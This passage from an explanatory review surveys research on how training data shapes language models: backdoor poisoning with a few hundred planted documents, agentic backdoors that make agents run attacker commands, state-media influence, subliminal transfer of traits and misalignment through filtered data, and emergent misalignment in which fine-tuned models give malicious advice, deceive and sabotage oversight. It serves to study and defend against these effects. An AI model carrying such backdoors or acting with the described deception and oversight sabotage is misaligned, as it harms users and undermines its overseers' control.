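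The comparison was slightly unfair to filtering, because the team tailored the added documents to the test but filtered with a crude list of words. When the team tried less tailored text, such as *Huckleberry Finn* rewritten to include a loyal AI companion, the results were much worse. Anthropic had more success with stories unrelated to its tests, possibly because its models were larger or because the stories explained the characters' reasoning. It is unclear how closely added text must match a situation to affect how a model behaves in it.

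These results give little reason to stop writing about the dangers of AI for fear that a model will learn from the warnings. A developer can add examples of good behaviour without finding or deleting the warnings, and a model trained without them would also learn less about which actions people object to. Tice and colleagues still see a use for filtering out text that would help a model misbehave successfully, such as detailed accounts of how developers monitor its reasoning. Such accounts provide knowledge, which filters have removed more reliably.

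## What outsiders put on the web: planted documents and state media

Anyone who publishes a page that a crawler can reach, or comments on somebody else's page, may add text to the next model's training data. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) measures how often such third-party text survives crawling, extraction and filtering. For public comments, it estimates a 0.15 per cent probability of inclusion over Common Crawl. Though small, this could affect more documents than Wikipedia contributes to Dolma 3, a recent open corpus of which it makes up 0.067 per cent.

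Some people deliberately publish material for crawlers to collect. *Anti-AI in the Wild* (2026) identifies 151 actions that involve poisoning training data and 64 that involve tarpits, programs that trap a crawler among generated pages. People who discuss these tools online disagree about whether the tools work. In 11 threads they claim that the output gets past training-data filters, and in 16 they expect the filters to remove it.

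An outsider might plant documents to make a model misbehave on a secret signal. Another might publish so much text, perhaps without thinking about models, that a model comes to treat one view of the world as normal. Researchers have tested both, and the two need different defences.

### A few hundred documents

A backdoor is a behaviour that a model learns from its training data and shows only when its input contains a particular trigger, such as an odd string of characters. Earlier research on backdoors in pretraining assumed that an attacker controls a fixed percentage of the corpus, for example 0.1 per cent. On that assumption, large models look fairly safe, because 0.1 per cent of a very large corpus is more text than most attackers could get into it.

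Souly, Rando and colleagues, mainly from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, tested the assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025). They trained models of 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion weights from scratch on about 20 tokens per weight, and also trained the two smaller sizes on half and on double that amount. For each of these eight combinations of model and corpus, they scattered 100, 250 or 500 planted documents at random through the training data. They trained every version with three different random seeds, for 72 models in all.

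The planted documents paired a trigger with gibberish, so that a model with a working backdoor would write normally until the trigger appeared and then produce nonsense. The team measured this with perplexity, which is $e^{L}$ for a next-token loss of $L$ and rises as text gets harder to predict. They counted a rise of more than 50 after the trigger as a successful attack. With 250 or 500 planted documents, the rise exceeded 200 at every model size by the end of training, but the attack failed with 100.

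A planted document had 1,680 tokens on average, and the largest model trained on about 260 billion tokens, so the planted share of its corpus was

$$\frac{250\times 1{,}680}{260{,}000{,}000{,}000}=\frac{420{,}000}{260{,}000{,}000{,}000}\approx 0.0000016,$$

or 0.00016 per cent. For the smallest model, with 12 billion tokens, the same 250 documents made up 0.0035 per cent. The share differed by a factor of more than 20 and the result was about the same. An attacker who really needed 0.1 per cent of the largest corpus would have had to plant about 155,000 documents of this length.

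Souly and colleagues found the same pattern in two other settings. They took a half-pretrained copy of Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion weights, and taught it to switch from English to German after a trigger. They varied the planted share from 0.1 to 5 per cent, and the attack's success again depended mostly on how many planted examples the model had seen. They also fine-tuned a finished assistant, Llama 3.1 8B, to comply with harmful requests when a trigger was present. Raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference to the attack's success.

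### Why the count matters and the share does not

Larger models train on more clean text, which should dilute the planted documents, but they also need fewer examples to learn. Souly and colleagues point to both effects, which roughly cancelled out in their experiments.

Mohri and colleagues' simplified model, which polls the relevant training text, suggests why dilution is so weak here. If $n$ planted documents and $m$ ordinary documents contain the trigger, then the planted share of the relevant text is

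$$\frac{n}{n+m}.$$

When nobody else uses the trigger, $m$ is zero and the share is 1, whether the corpus has 12 billion tokens or 260 billion. The extra clean text in the larger corpus contains no examples of the trigger followed by something sensible. This explanation is incomplete because it doesn't show why 100 documents fail and 250 succeed. Souly and colleagues suspect that a model needs a certain number of successive updates on planted text. In the Pythia experiments, packing many planted examples into each batch reduced the number of these updates, and the attack then needed more examples.

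Where every document in the corpus is relevant, the share does matter. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, measured how corrupted text affects a model's general ability to predict clean text, with no trigger involved. If $\varepsilon$ is the corrupted share of the training tokens, the relative rise in perplexity on clean text was approximately

$$\Delta(\varepsilon)\approx C\,\varepsilon^{a}.$$

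In simple theory, $a$ should be 2. A small corrupted share moves the weights by an amount proportional to $\varepsilon$, and the loss is flat near the best setting of the weights, so it rises only with the square of that movement. The measured exponents were not whole numbers, and both $a$ and $C$ varied with model size and training time. Halder and colleagues attribute this to rare examples that account for much of what a model learns. But their formula is an empirical fit to fairly small models, and they used larger corrupted shares than backdoor studies do.

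This difference makes backdoors hard to notice. A few hundred documents can be too small a share of the training data to affect a model's general quality, yet contain every example of a particular string.

### What this asks of a filter

A filter meant to remove a subject can miss some documents and still work, because a model can learn only so much from the few that remain. But whether a backdoor attack works depends on the absolute number of planted documents that the filter misses. If $n$ planted documents reach the filter and its recall is $r$, then $n(1-r)$ of them get through. At a recall of 98 per cent, the figure for O'Brien and colleagues' keyword list, 250 of 12,500 documents get through. To let only 100 through, the filter needs a recall of 60 per cent against 250 documents, but 99 per cent against 10,000.

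False alarms are a smaller problem. In a corpus of a billion documents, a filter that wrongly deleted one in a thousand would remove a million harmless documents along with the 250 planted ones, but developers delete far more than that for quality. Knowing what to delete is harder. Unlike O'Brien and colleagues, who had papers on a known subject, a developer has no sample of a trigger that nobody has reported, and so cannot measure the filter's recall. Reading a random sample of the corpus would not help either, because only 250 documents in a billion contain the trigger.

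The evidence also leaves open how many documents a real attack would need. Souly and colleagues put the planted documents directly into the training data, so their figure is the number that must reach the corpus. Someone posting on the open web may have to publish many more, because the documents must also get past the crawler, the extraction program and the quality filters. A production model trained on 15 trillion tokens also uses nearly 60 times as much text as the 13-billion-weight model, which had the largest corpus in the experiments, and the number of documents needed might not stay constant at that scale.

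### Whether a backdoor survives later training

Producing gibberish after a trigger is a nuisance, and Souly and colleagues chose this behaviour because they could measure it during pretraining. They leave open whether more complex behaviour would require more planted documents. They also found that further training on clean text slowly weakened the language-switching backdoor. The speed depended on how the planted examples had been mixed in, but with only three cases to compare, they drew no general rule. They did not test whether any of their pretraining backdoors would survive post-training.

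Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, studied that question using a more dangerous behaviour. They pretrained models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion weights on 100 billion tokens, then used only clean data to train each one as an agent that runs commands on a computer. The planted documents made up 0.1 per cent of the corpus and were meant to make the finished agent run a command chosen by the attacker when it encountered a trigger. The team tested an artificial trigger, which an attacker would have to get into the agent's input, and one that can occur naturally in a user's request. They counted the attack as successful on a prompt if the agent issued the command at least once in 32 attempts.

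| Model size | Natural trigger | Artificial trigger |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion weights | 13.1% | 2.1% |
| 1.7 billion weights | 51.9% | 4.0% |
| 4 billion weights | 92.7% | 10.5% |

Allowing 32 attempts makes the figures look high. If all prompts were equally vulnerable, a success rate of about 8 per cent per attempt would produce the 92.7 per cent. That rate per attempt is still serious for an agent that many people use all day.

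Clean post-training did very little to remove the backdoor. Right after pretraining, the models seldom issued the command because they had not yet learned the format agents use. The backdoor appeared once supervised fine-tuning taught them that format. For the largest model and the natural trigger, the success rate was 92.0 per cent after supervised fine-tuning, 91.3 per cent after training on pairs of better and worse answers, and 92.7 per cent after reinforcement learning. The models with backdoors did as well as clean ones on ordinary ability tests and almost never issued the command without the trigger, so a standard evaluation would not have revealed the backdoor.

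The experiment does not show that a few hundred documents could do this. The planted share of 0.1 per cent amounted to about 500,000 short documents. When the team cut the number to 2,500, using the artificial trigger and the largest model, the agent issued the command on 1.4 per cent of prompts. With 50,000 documents, the rate was only 0.8 per cent. Each figure comes from a single training run, so a good part of both is probably noise. All of these corpora were the same size, so changing the number of planted documents also changed their share. Whether the number alone matters for a behaviour like this one remains open.

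#### Defences

Developers could give trusted sources more weight than anonymous web text and screen for planted documents. Hu and colleagues recommend this but do not expect it to be enough. They write that filters would need "near-perfect recall", and the planted text that worked best in their tests read like ordinary prose. They expect more from checking what an agent does. Whatever the trigger, the agent has to run a command, so the developer can confine the agent to a sealed environment, give it few permissions, have a classifier screen each command, or require a person to approve the risky ones.

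Blocking commands protects the user but gives the developer no more control over what the model learned. It also wouldn't stop a backdoor that only changed the advice a model gives, because there would be no command to block. Souly and colleagues mention training for longer on clean data and using methods to draw hidden behaviour out of a finished model as other possible defences. Hu and colleagues do not know how midtraining would affect a backdoor.

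### News that a government has scripted

In *State media control influences large language models* (*Nature*, 2026), Waight, Yang and colleagues argue that a government's control of its newspapers already affects what commercial models say. This influence does not require a trigger, and the government may not be thinking of language models at all. They chose China as their main case, partly because they could trace particular articles there to the state. Their collection of what they call state-coordinated media contains 530,694 newspaper articles that followed scripts from the central government, and 198,872 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches the political thought of Xi Jinping.

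The argument rests on six studies, which support different kinds of conclusion.

| Study | What the team did | What the result can establish |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Compared the articles with an open corpus | The text is in data that developers can train on |
| 2 | Had commercial models complete distinctive phrases | The models probably saw the phrases in training |
| 3 | Trained an open model further on different Chinese texts | Such text causes more favourable answers in that model |
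| 4 | Put the same questions to commercial models in Chinese and English | The language of the question changes the answer, for whatever reason |
| 5 | Repeated study 4 with real users' questions | The difference appears with questions people really ask |
| 6 | Compared answers about 37 countries | Favourable answers go together with low press freedom |

#### Traces in the corpus and in the models

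CulturaX is a cleaned and deduplicated corpus of 6.3 trillion tokens, drawn from Common Crawl. The team compared its nearly 190 million Chinese documents with the state-coordinated articles by counting shared five-word sequences. They counted two documents as a match if their similarity was at least 0.2, which means a fifth of the sequences are the same when the documents are of equal length and have no repeated sequences. About 3.1 million documents (1.64 per cent) matched. Among documents that mention particular political leaders or institutions, the rate ranged from 3 to 24 per cent.

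Waight and colleagues report that the documents making up the 1.64 per cent outnumber those from Chinese Wikipedia by 41 to 1. This somewhat overstates the difference, because they counted copied phrasing anywhere on the web but Wikipedia pages only from Wikipedia's own site. When they searched for text copied from Wikipedia in the same way, the ratio fell to 12 to 1, which is still large.

Only 12 per cent of the matching documents came from a known government or news site, so a developer who blocked those sites would miss most of the documents. Brandon Stewart, one of the researchers, told Rediff that the same phrasing moves through newspapers, apps, reposts and ordinary web pages until it looks like part of the general information environment.

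Nobody outside the companies can search a commercial corpus this way, so the second study tested whether the models had memorised the text. The team picked 20-word phrases typical of the state-coordinated articles, gave models the first ten words, and counted a phrase as memorised if the model's continuation nearly matched the rest. The models completed between 3 and almost 10 per cent of the phrases, at least as high a share as for common phrases from the rest of the Chinese web. This is good evidence that the wording was in the training data, though it cannot show which sources it came from.

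The study used models that companies have since retired. *Memorization Evidence*, on the companion website, repeats it with 2026 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, and finds higher rates in newer and larger models. Part of that rise may come from changes in the test. The newer models were told to continue the text without comment and could write four times as much, which gave a matching phrase more chances to appear. Neither change affects the comparison between the two kinds of phrase within one model.

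#### The training experiment

Only the third study tests directly whether the text changes a model's answers. The team further pretrained Llama 2 13B, an open model that had been trained on very little Chinese text, on one of three sets of Chinese documents. The sets were scripted news, unscripted articles from state-controlled media matched to the scripted ones by topic and date, and a random sample of other Chinese web text. The team then fine-tuned every version, as well as the original model, on the same English instructions. GPT-4o judged whether each version's answers to 144 questions about China were more favourable to the Chinese government than those of the fine-tuned original.

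After retraining on 6,400 scripted articles, the model gave the more favourable answer almost 80 per cent of the time. The other two sets raised the rate by less. The comparison is well designed because the matched articles separate the effect of the script from the effect of training on Chinese news about the same events. The original model and the one trained on general web text answered yes to "Is China an autocracy?", while the model trained on 64,000 scripted articles answered that China is a democracy.

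The effect was strongest for questions in Chinese. It also appeared in Japanese and, more weakly, in Korean. Both languages share some written characters, and therefore some tokens, with Chinese. Answers in English also changed.

The experiment shows that scripted news can have this effect, but not how much it has affected any commercial model. The researchers trained the model on the articles in one unbroken run at the end of pretraining, whereas in CulturaX the articles are scattered among 60 times as many other Chinese documents. In their Good Authority article, *State media control impacts the output of U.S.-based LLMs*, the researchers advise caution because recently added documents influence a model more. Baines and colleagues' trading charter is another reason for caution, since a few later examples displaced it.

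#### Chinese questions and English questions

If Chinese text has the most effect on answers in Chinese, a commercial model should give more favourable answers about the Chinese government in Chinese than in English. In a test registered in advance, the team put political questions to GPT-3.5 in both languages, translated the answers so that each pair was in one language, and asked nine research assistants which answer was more favourable. They chose the answer to the Chinese-language question 75.3 per cent of the time when the question was about China and 52.8 per cent of the time, close to chance, when it was not.

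When a language model was the judge, the larger model in each family showed the bigger gap: 84.0 per cent for GPT-4o against 72.6 for GPT-3.5, and 88.2 per cent for Claude Opus against 68.8 for Claude Sonnet. The pattern also held for real questions that people had typed into ChatGPT or posted on Chinese question-and-answer sites.

Because the researchers changed only the language, they can be confident that it made the difference, but the reason is less certain. People who write in Chinese may view China more favourably than people who write in English, even without censorship, and a model would learn that too. The matched articles in the third study are evidence that this isn't the full explanation, but that study used a different, smaller model.

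Direct control appears to have a stronger effect. DeepSeek-R1, whose Chinese developer operates under Chinese regulation, gave more favourable answers than GPT-4o to 99 per cent of the questions in both languages.

#### Thirty-seven countries

For the last study, the team looked for countries that are home to at least 70 per cent of their national language's speakers, so that one government has most of the influence over what people write in that language. It found 37 suitable countries and asked about 134 questions on each, in English and in the national language. The less free a country's press, the more the answers in its own language tended to favour those in power. In the countries with the freest press, answers in the national language differed little from those in English or were slightly less favourable.

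This is a correlation between countries, which differ in many ways besides their newspapers. For example, a model might give blander and more polite answers about everything in a language with little text on the web. The researchers checked for that by asking about the United States and China in the same languages, and the trend did not appear. The original trend persisted when they used Spanish or Chinese instead of English for comparison. A less direct explanation, such as a difference in how people in these countries write about any authority, is harder to rule out.

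*Cross-National Audit* repeats the study with current models and again finds more favourable answers where the press is less free. It leaves out questions that a model refused to answer, which the original study had kept. This removed 2.5 per cent of the questions for GPT-5.5 and a third for DeepSeek V4 Pro, so the DeepSeek result covers only the two-thirds that the model answered.

Together, the studies give strong evidence that state media affects commercial models, but only weak evidence of how much. Margaret Roberts, another of the researchers, told Rediff that the findings do not show that companies are courting these governments, or that the governments run their media with chatbots in mind. Waight and colleagues also found signs of the same influence in a harmless area, national vaccination schedules, where health authorities publish a lot of consistent text.

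### A hidden trigger and a changed norm

Under the polling model, planted documents can have an effect even at a millionth of a corpus, because they can still be all of the text that contains their trigger. State-coordinated articles, by contrast, are mixed with everything else that people write in Chinese about the same leaders, so their share of that text should matter. In some political subjects, it approaches a quarter. Few outsiders have the newspapers, staff and years of publishing that this kind of influence takes, whereas one person with a few hundred web pages might be able to plant a backdoor.

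A shift in a model's usual answers is easier to detect than a backdoor. A user who reads two languages can ask the same question in both and compare the answers, but only someone who already has the trigger can see a backdoor. Waight and colleagues also correctly predicted the direction of the shift from knowing something about who had written the text. By contrast, a developer could know almost everything about the corpus and still have no reason to expect the backdoor.

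The documents that plant a backdoor are easier to remove than state media, at least in principle. A developer who found the 250 documents could delete them and retrain without losing anything of value. Deleting every page that repeats a government's phrasing would remove much of what a Chinese corpus says about Chinese politics, including pages that quote an official in order to disagree. Filtering also cannot restore criticism that censors kept from being published. Adding text might do more, as it did in Tice and colleagues' experiments with stories about AI. But the developer would then have to decide what a fair account of the Chinese government looks like, and the English-language text that the studies use for comparison isn't neutral either.

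## Training data whose effects do not show in its content

A developer who found and read a planted backdoor document could see that something was wrong, and a reader who knows Chinese politics can often recognise a scripted article. In two experiments published in *Nature* in 2026, the training data gave a reader far fewer signs of its effect on the model. In one, a model came to favour owls after training on lists of numbers. In the other, models trained to write faulty code started giving malicious answers to questions unrelated to code.

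### Owls in a list of numbers

Companies often train one model (the student) on text generated by another (the teacher), a practice called distillation. A company concerned about the teacher's faults can filter the text before training the student on it. *Subliminal Learning* (Cloud, Le and colleagues, 2025) tested whether filtering is enough to keep those faults out of the student.

Researchers made a teacher model by prompting it to love owls, then had it continue lists of numbers, producing outputs such as "(285, 574, 384, …)". They discarded every output that broke a strict format, so no word about owls could get through. Then they fine-tuned the original model, without the prompt, on the remaining lists and asked it questions such as what its favourite animal was.

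In the journal version, the teacher and student were both GPT-4.1. A student trained on numbers from a teacher with a favourite animal or tree named that favourite over 60 per cent of the time, according to Nature Asia's *LLM traits can leak into other models through hidden signals in data* (2026). A student trained on numbers from a teacher with no favourite named the same animal or tree 12 per cent of the time. This control is needed because fine-tuning on numbers might by itself change what a model says about animals.

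Misalignment passed from teacher to student in the same way. Cloud and colleagues had a misaligned teacher write number lists and removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666, but a student trained on the remaining numbers still gave harmful answers. In a more realistic version, the teacher solved mathematics problems and wrote out its reasoning. The team kept only reasoning that reached the correct answer and showed no sign of misalignment. A student trained on this reasoning still became misaligned, while students trained on reasoning from aligned teachers did not. The effect also appeared when the teacher wrote code.

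Cloud and colleagues checked whether the filters had missed something. They asked language models to classify the data by its hidden trait, put examples in a model's prompt instead of training on them, and read many examples themselves. None of these methods reliably revealed the trait.

Later research found that much of the signal lies in a few tokens. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) reports that Schrodi and colleagues traced it to rare positions where teachers with different traits would write different tokens. Leaving those tokens out of the loss mostly stopped the transfer. *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift* (2026) measured how much more probable each token is under an owl-loving prompt than under a neutral one. On average, five tokens in a sequence accounted for about 67 per cent of the total difference. But finding these tokens requires comparing the teacher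 with teachers that have other traits. *Can Data Attribution Filter Out Subliminal Learning?* (2026) warns that a developer who does not know which trait to look for may have no such teachers.

The owl result could also mean only that the student became more likely to mention owls, not that it learned to like them. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* points out that the teachers in these experiments always favour the thing in question, so the two are hard to tell apart. The misalignment results are harder to explain as more frequent mention alone, because there the harmful answers are themselves the trait.

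### Why unrelated outputs move the student

Cloud and colleagues proved a theorem that explains part of this. If teacher and student start with the same weights, one sufficiently small training step on any of the teacher's outputs moves the student towards the teacher or leaves it where it is.

Suppose both models start with weights $\theta_0$, and the teacher acquires its trait in one small step that changes its weights by $\Delta$. Take any input $x$. The teacher's output on $x$ shifts by about $J\Delta$, where $J$ is a table of how fast each part of the output changes as each weight changes. The student is still at $\theta_0$, so its output differs from the teacher's by that same $J\Delta$. If the student takes a gradient step to shrink the squared difference, its weights change by

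$$\Delta_S = \eta\, J^{\top} J\, \Delta .$$

To see whether this change points towards the teacher, multiply it by the teacher's own change:

$$\Delta\cdot\Delta_S = \eta\,\lVert J\Delta\rVert^2 \ge 0 .$$

Because a square cannot be negative, the student moves at least partly in the teacher's direction, unless the teacher's new trait does not change the teacher's output for $x$, in which case the student does not move. The argument does not depend on the meaning of $x$, so it applies to a list of numbers as well as to a question about owls.

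A model with two weights shows how this works. The teacher and student both start with weights of 0, and the teacher's training moves its weights to 0.3 and 0.1. On an unrelated input, the output is the first weight minus twice the second, so the teacher outputs $0.3-0.2=0.1$ and the student outputs 0. With a learning rate of 0.1, one training step toward the teacher's output changes the student's weights to 0.01 and −0.02. The second weight moves away from the teacher's, but the squared distance between the two models' weights still falls from 0.1 to 0.0985.

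The result is a special case of the product $g_a\cdot g_b$, whose sign determines whether learning one passage helps with another. For two ordinary passages, the product can be positive or negative. Here one gradient comes from learning the trait and the other from copying a model that has just learned it, so the product cannot be negative. When it is positive, copying lowers the student's loss on the trait, even though the student never trains on the trait.

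The guarantee depends on the student and teacher starting with the same weights. If the student starts with different weights, the difference between the two outputs mostly reflects the different starting points, and the student's table $J$ differs from the teacher's. The product is then no longer a square and could be negative. Li, Ying and colleagues (2026) work through the same one-step case in *Why Ghost Outputs Teach* for a network with two separate sets of outputs, and they also need shared weights to get a square.

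### From one step to a whole training run

The theorem gives a direction for one tiny training step, but it doesn't determine how far the student will move. Real training takes many steps, after which the student's weights have moved away from their starting point.

Kitkana and Arora (2026), in *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*, tracked the effect through a full training run in a small network that recognises handwritten digits. The network has ten outputs for the digits and three extra outputs with no assigned meaning. The teacher learned to recognise digits. The student started from the same weights, saw only random noise, and learned to match the teacher's three extra outputs. Across 100 repetitions of the experiment, the student recognised an average of 55 per cent of digits without having trained on any digits or labels. Guessing would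 give 10 per cent.

The two gradients pointed in slightly similar directions on about 78 per cent of the steps, though on average they were almost at right angles. When Kitkana and Arora removed the part of each step that helped with digits, accuracy fell to 10 per cent, but the student still matched the three extra outputs as well as before. So a very weak alignment between the gradients, repeated over a whole run, was enough to teach the student to recognise digits.

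How much the student picks up from the teacher depends heavily on what it copies. *Quantum Subliminal Learning* (Zhang and Chen, 2026) also tested ordinary networks, using a teacher that had learned to confuse pictures of trousers and sandals. The student copied only the teacher's answers on handwritten digits. A narrow network picked up some of the confusion, wider ones picked up less, and networks of a type designed for images picked up almost none. In a test more like Kitkana and Arora's, transfer also weakened once the teacher had moved far from the starting point it shared with the student. The theorem rules out the student's first step being away from the teacher, but the step towards the teacher can be too small to notice.

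*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) gives a more specific account for language models. A prompt such as "You love cats" shifts the teacher's activations in a fairly constant direction, and a student trained on the teacher's numbers learns a similar shift. Blank and colleagues removed this direction from the teacher while it wrote the numbers, and nearly all of the effect disappeared. Reversing the student's shift along its own learned direction removed over half of its new preference.

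This account also predicts which traits students will acquire. For four of the 16 animals tested, including raccoons and giraffes, no steering direction made the original model favour the animal, and students did not acquire a preference for it either.

Blank and colleagues also found that the transfer depends on conditions that are not in the theorem. Plain gradient descent failed to pass on the trait, because a few weights with very large gradients dominated each step. The transfer needed the usual kind of optimiser, which scales the step separately for each weight. It also needed low-rank fine-tuning, which saves compute by freezing the model's own weights and training a small set of added ones. When the team trained all the weights, the student still learned something of the teacher's direction, but less consistently, and the preference did not transfer.

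### A web written by many models

The main limit on subliminal learning is that the teacher and student usually have to share a base model. Students based on OpenAI's GPT-4.1 nano picked up traits from numbers generated by a teacher based on the same model, but students based on Alibaba's Qwen2.5 did not. Traits did pass between GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o, and Cloud and colleagues think this is probably because OpenAI trained both from the same checkpoint, a saved copy of a model's weights. The journal article, *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, states the condition a little more loosely in its abstract, which requires the same or "behaviourally matched" base models.

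According to Blank and colleagues, this happens because two models can represent the same trait by different directions, and each direction affects the choice of numbers in ways peculiar to its model. When they steered OLMo, an open model, with its own directions for various traits, it became worse at predicting numbers that Qwen had written with the same traits. Learning its own version of a trait would therefore not help a student based on OLMo predict Qwen's numbers.

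This matters for the web because language models now write much of it. Dolezal, Alam and colleagues (2026) give the best-known estimate in *The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet*. They took monthly samples of newly archived pages from the Internet Archive, covering August 2022 to May 2025, kept English pages with at least one paragraph of 100 words, and ran a detector called Pangram on each page's longest paragraph. By mid-2025 the detector classified about 35 per cent of newly published websites as AI-generated or AI-assisted, up from roughly zero before ChatGPT's launch in late 2022.

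A crawl also contains older pages, so the share of AI text in a new corpus is lower than the share among new pages. Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, sampled 5.1 million pages in all languages from Common Crawl and corrected for detector errors. They estimate that about 24 per cent of all crawlable pages contained AI-generated or AI-edited text in August 2026, and that the share had risen by 8.1 percentage points a year since January 2025. It was lowest, at 11.6 per cent, on the few hundred sites that other important sites link to most, and highest, at 27.5 per cent, on small-business and personal sites at the edge of the web. Pew Research Center used another method and found signs of AI authorship on 35 per cent of the pages in a July 2026 crawl that were dated after ChatGPT's release, which agrees with Dolezal and colleagues' figure for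 new pages.

Developers usually start pretraining from random weights, so a new model does not share a starting point with any of the models that wrote this text, and the theorem does not apply to it. The text also comes from many different models with different prompts, so any hidden signals in it should mostly push the new model in unrelated directions. On present evidence, a new model is unlikely to inherit one chatbot's hidden preferences from a general crawl.

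*Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) cites a study by Draganov and colleagues in which traits passed even between different models when the teacher answered a broad range of requests instead of continuing numbers. Such a signal presumably depends less on one model's quirks and more on slight differences of tone or emphasis that any model could learn. This is some concern for web data, which is also broad. But Draganov and colleagues took all their text from teachers with one chosen trait, and a crawl does not have that consistency.

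AI-written pages can also influence a model through their visible content. Dolezal and colleagues scored these pages about twice as high for positive sentiment as other pages, and found them 33 per cent more similar to one another in meaning. They found no significant sign that the spread of such pages had made the web less accurate. A model trained on more of this text may well produce more cheerful and more uniform writing, simply by learning to predict it.

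The risk is greater with text that a company generates for itself, because when one version of a model writes training examples for the next, the two may well share the same base model. Kutasov and colleagues did something similar when they trained Claude on answers written under instructions that they then deleted. Some of the benefit could have been passed on in the same way as the owl preference, although the answers also stated their ethical reasons openly. A fault that the company had not noticed in the earlier model would be passed on in the same way. Cloud and colleagues conclude that safety tests may need to examine where training data came from as well as how the finished model behaves. A company can record which model wrote its own synthetic text, but web pages rarely include the name of the model that wrote them.

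### Insecure code and malicious advice

Betley and colleagues reported the other *Nature* experiment in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (January 2026). They fine-tuned models on about 6,000 requests for programming help, each followed by code with a security flaw that the answer did not mention. The models then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code, such as what they would do as ruler of the world. Betley and colleagues call this emergent misalignment.

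On a selected set of questions, GPT-4o fine-tuned on insecure code gave misaligned answers about 20 per cent of the time, while the original GPT-4o almost never did. With the more recent GPT-4.1, the rate reached about 50 per cent. In a control experiment, the training data contained the same kind of insecure code, but the user had asked for it for a class on computer security. Models trained on that version stayed aligned, so flawed code alone was not enough to cause the change. It also mattered that the assistant appeared to be hiding the flaws from a user who wanted working code.

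A reader can see more in this dataset than in a list of numbers. A security expert would notice the flaws and might well reject the data, but would see little reason to expect a model trained on it to give advice on committing crimes.

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI repeated and extended the experiment in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025). They had GPT-4o write questions in eight subjects, including health, law and car maintenance, along with correct, obviously wrong and subtly wrong answers. They then fine-tuned copies of GPT-4o on each set and tested them with 44 unrelated prompts. One copy trained on bad advice about cars was asked for ten ways to make money quickly, and its suggestions included robbing a bank and starting a Ponzi scheme.

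| Training | Result on unrelated prompts |
|---|---|
| Insecure code | Broad misalignment |
| Wrong advice in any of eight subjects | Broad misalignment, at higher rates than with code |
| Correct code or correct advice | No broad misalignment |
| Wrong advice, given to a model without safety training | Broad misalignment |
| Reinforcement learning that rewards wrong answers | Broad misalignment |
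| Cheating on real programming tasks | No broad misalignment, but more deception and more sabotage of oversight |
| Data written by people | Broad misalignment only if the new model was slightly incoherent or the original slightly misaligned |

Subtly wrong advice, which is harder to catch by reading the data, did slightly more damage than obviously wrong advice. Part of that gap may come from the scoring, because models trained on absurd advice gave more absurd answers, which Wang and colleagues counted as incoherent. The last two rows of the table are more reassuring, because the effect was clearest with synthetic data that was wrong throughout and was weaker or absent in settings closer to what a developer might meet by accident.

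Other researchers have widely reproduced the effect. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) describes it as robust across model families, sizes and fine-tuning methods, including one that trains only a tiny addition to the network. It also reports that different datasets can make models misaligned in different ways, so a single rate of misalignment leaves out much about how a model is misaligned.

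### Explanations for the spread

The most popular explanation is that the model can play many characters, and fine-tuning changes which one it plays. An assistant that secretly writes insecure code is much more like some of these characters than others.

The classroom control fits this well. Suppose a model starts out 99 per cent committed to an honest assistant and 1 per cent to a malicious one. Suppose also that the honest assistant would hide a flaw in someone's code once in a thousand requests, and the malicious one in half of them. By Bayes' rule, after one example of a hidden flaw the probability of the malicious character is

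$$\frac{0.01\times0.5}{0.01\times0.5+0.99\times0.001}\approx 0.83 .$$

If the user asks for insecure code for a class, both characters would supply it, so the example leaves the probability at 1 per cent. These numbers are invented, and gradient descent does not apply Bayes' rule. But a training step raises the probability of the answers in the data, and it can do so by raising the probability of a character who would give them.

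Wang and colleagues found more direct evidence inside GPT-4o. They used a sparse autoencoder, the tool Rathi and Radford used to label medical tokens, to split the model's activations into 2.1 million features, and looked for those that became more active after training on bad advice. Ten features strongly controlled misalignment. The team named the most effective one "toxic persona". Adding its direction to the original GPT-4o's activations made the model misaligned, and subtracting it from the misaligned models' activations suppressed the behaviour. The feature was active in every misaligned model they examined.

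OpenAI's o3-mini also became misaligned in the reinforcement learning experiments, even though it received only a score for each answer, which carries far less information than a written example. Wang and colleagues take this as a sign that training drew on a representation the model already had. In its written reasoning, the model sometimes described itself as having a "bad boy" persona, or mentioned characters that people had invented to get past ChatGPT's safeguards.

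Some researchers think that explaining the effect in terms of personas makes it sound stranger than it is. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) criticises explanations that rely on complicated, subjectively defined manipulations of a model's internals. It asks instead whether the base model already treats the training examples and the test questions as similar. If it does, the spread from one to the other is ordinary generalisation, and it seems surprising only because people think of the two as different subjects.

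Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, report results that fit this view. The activations a test question produced before the narrow fine-tuning could predict how aligned the model's answer would be afterwards. Fine-tuning also shifted the activations for training prompts and test prompts in similar directions. The two explanations need not conflict, since a shared character could be why the model represents the prompts similarly. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* describes the cause as still contested and argues that training setups have differed too much for anyone to test the explanations against one another.

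### Bird names and business skills

Betley and colleagues later looked for odd generalisation from harmless data. In *Weird generalization and inductive backdoors* (2025), they fine-tuned a model on outdated bird names, and it began to behave as if it were living in the 19th century. The character explanation applies here too. A writer who uses obsolete bird names probably lived when they were current, and would also have Victorian views on other subjects. The result seems almost sensible in hindsight, but someone checking a list of bird names for errors would be unlikely to think of testing for it.

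Anthropic trained Claude Opus 4.7, a commercial model, partly on data meant to teach business skills, and found after release that the data had made the model more dishonest. Anthropic left that training out of the next version, Claude Opus 4.8.

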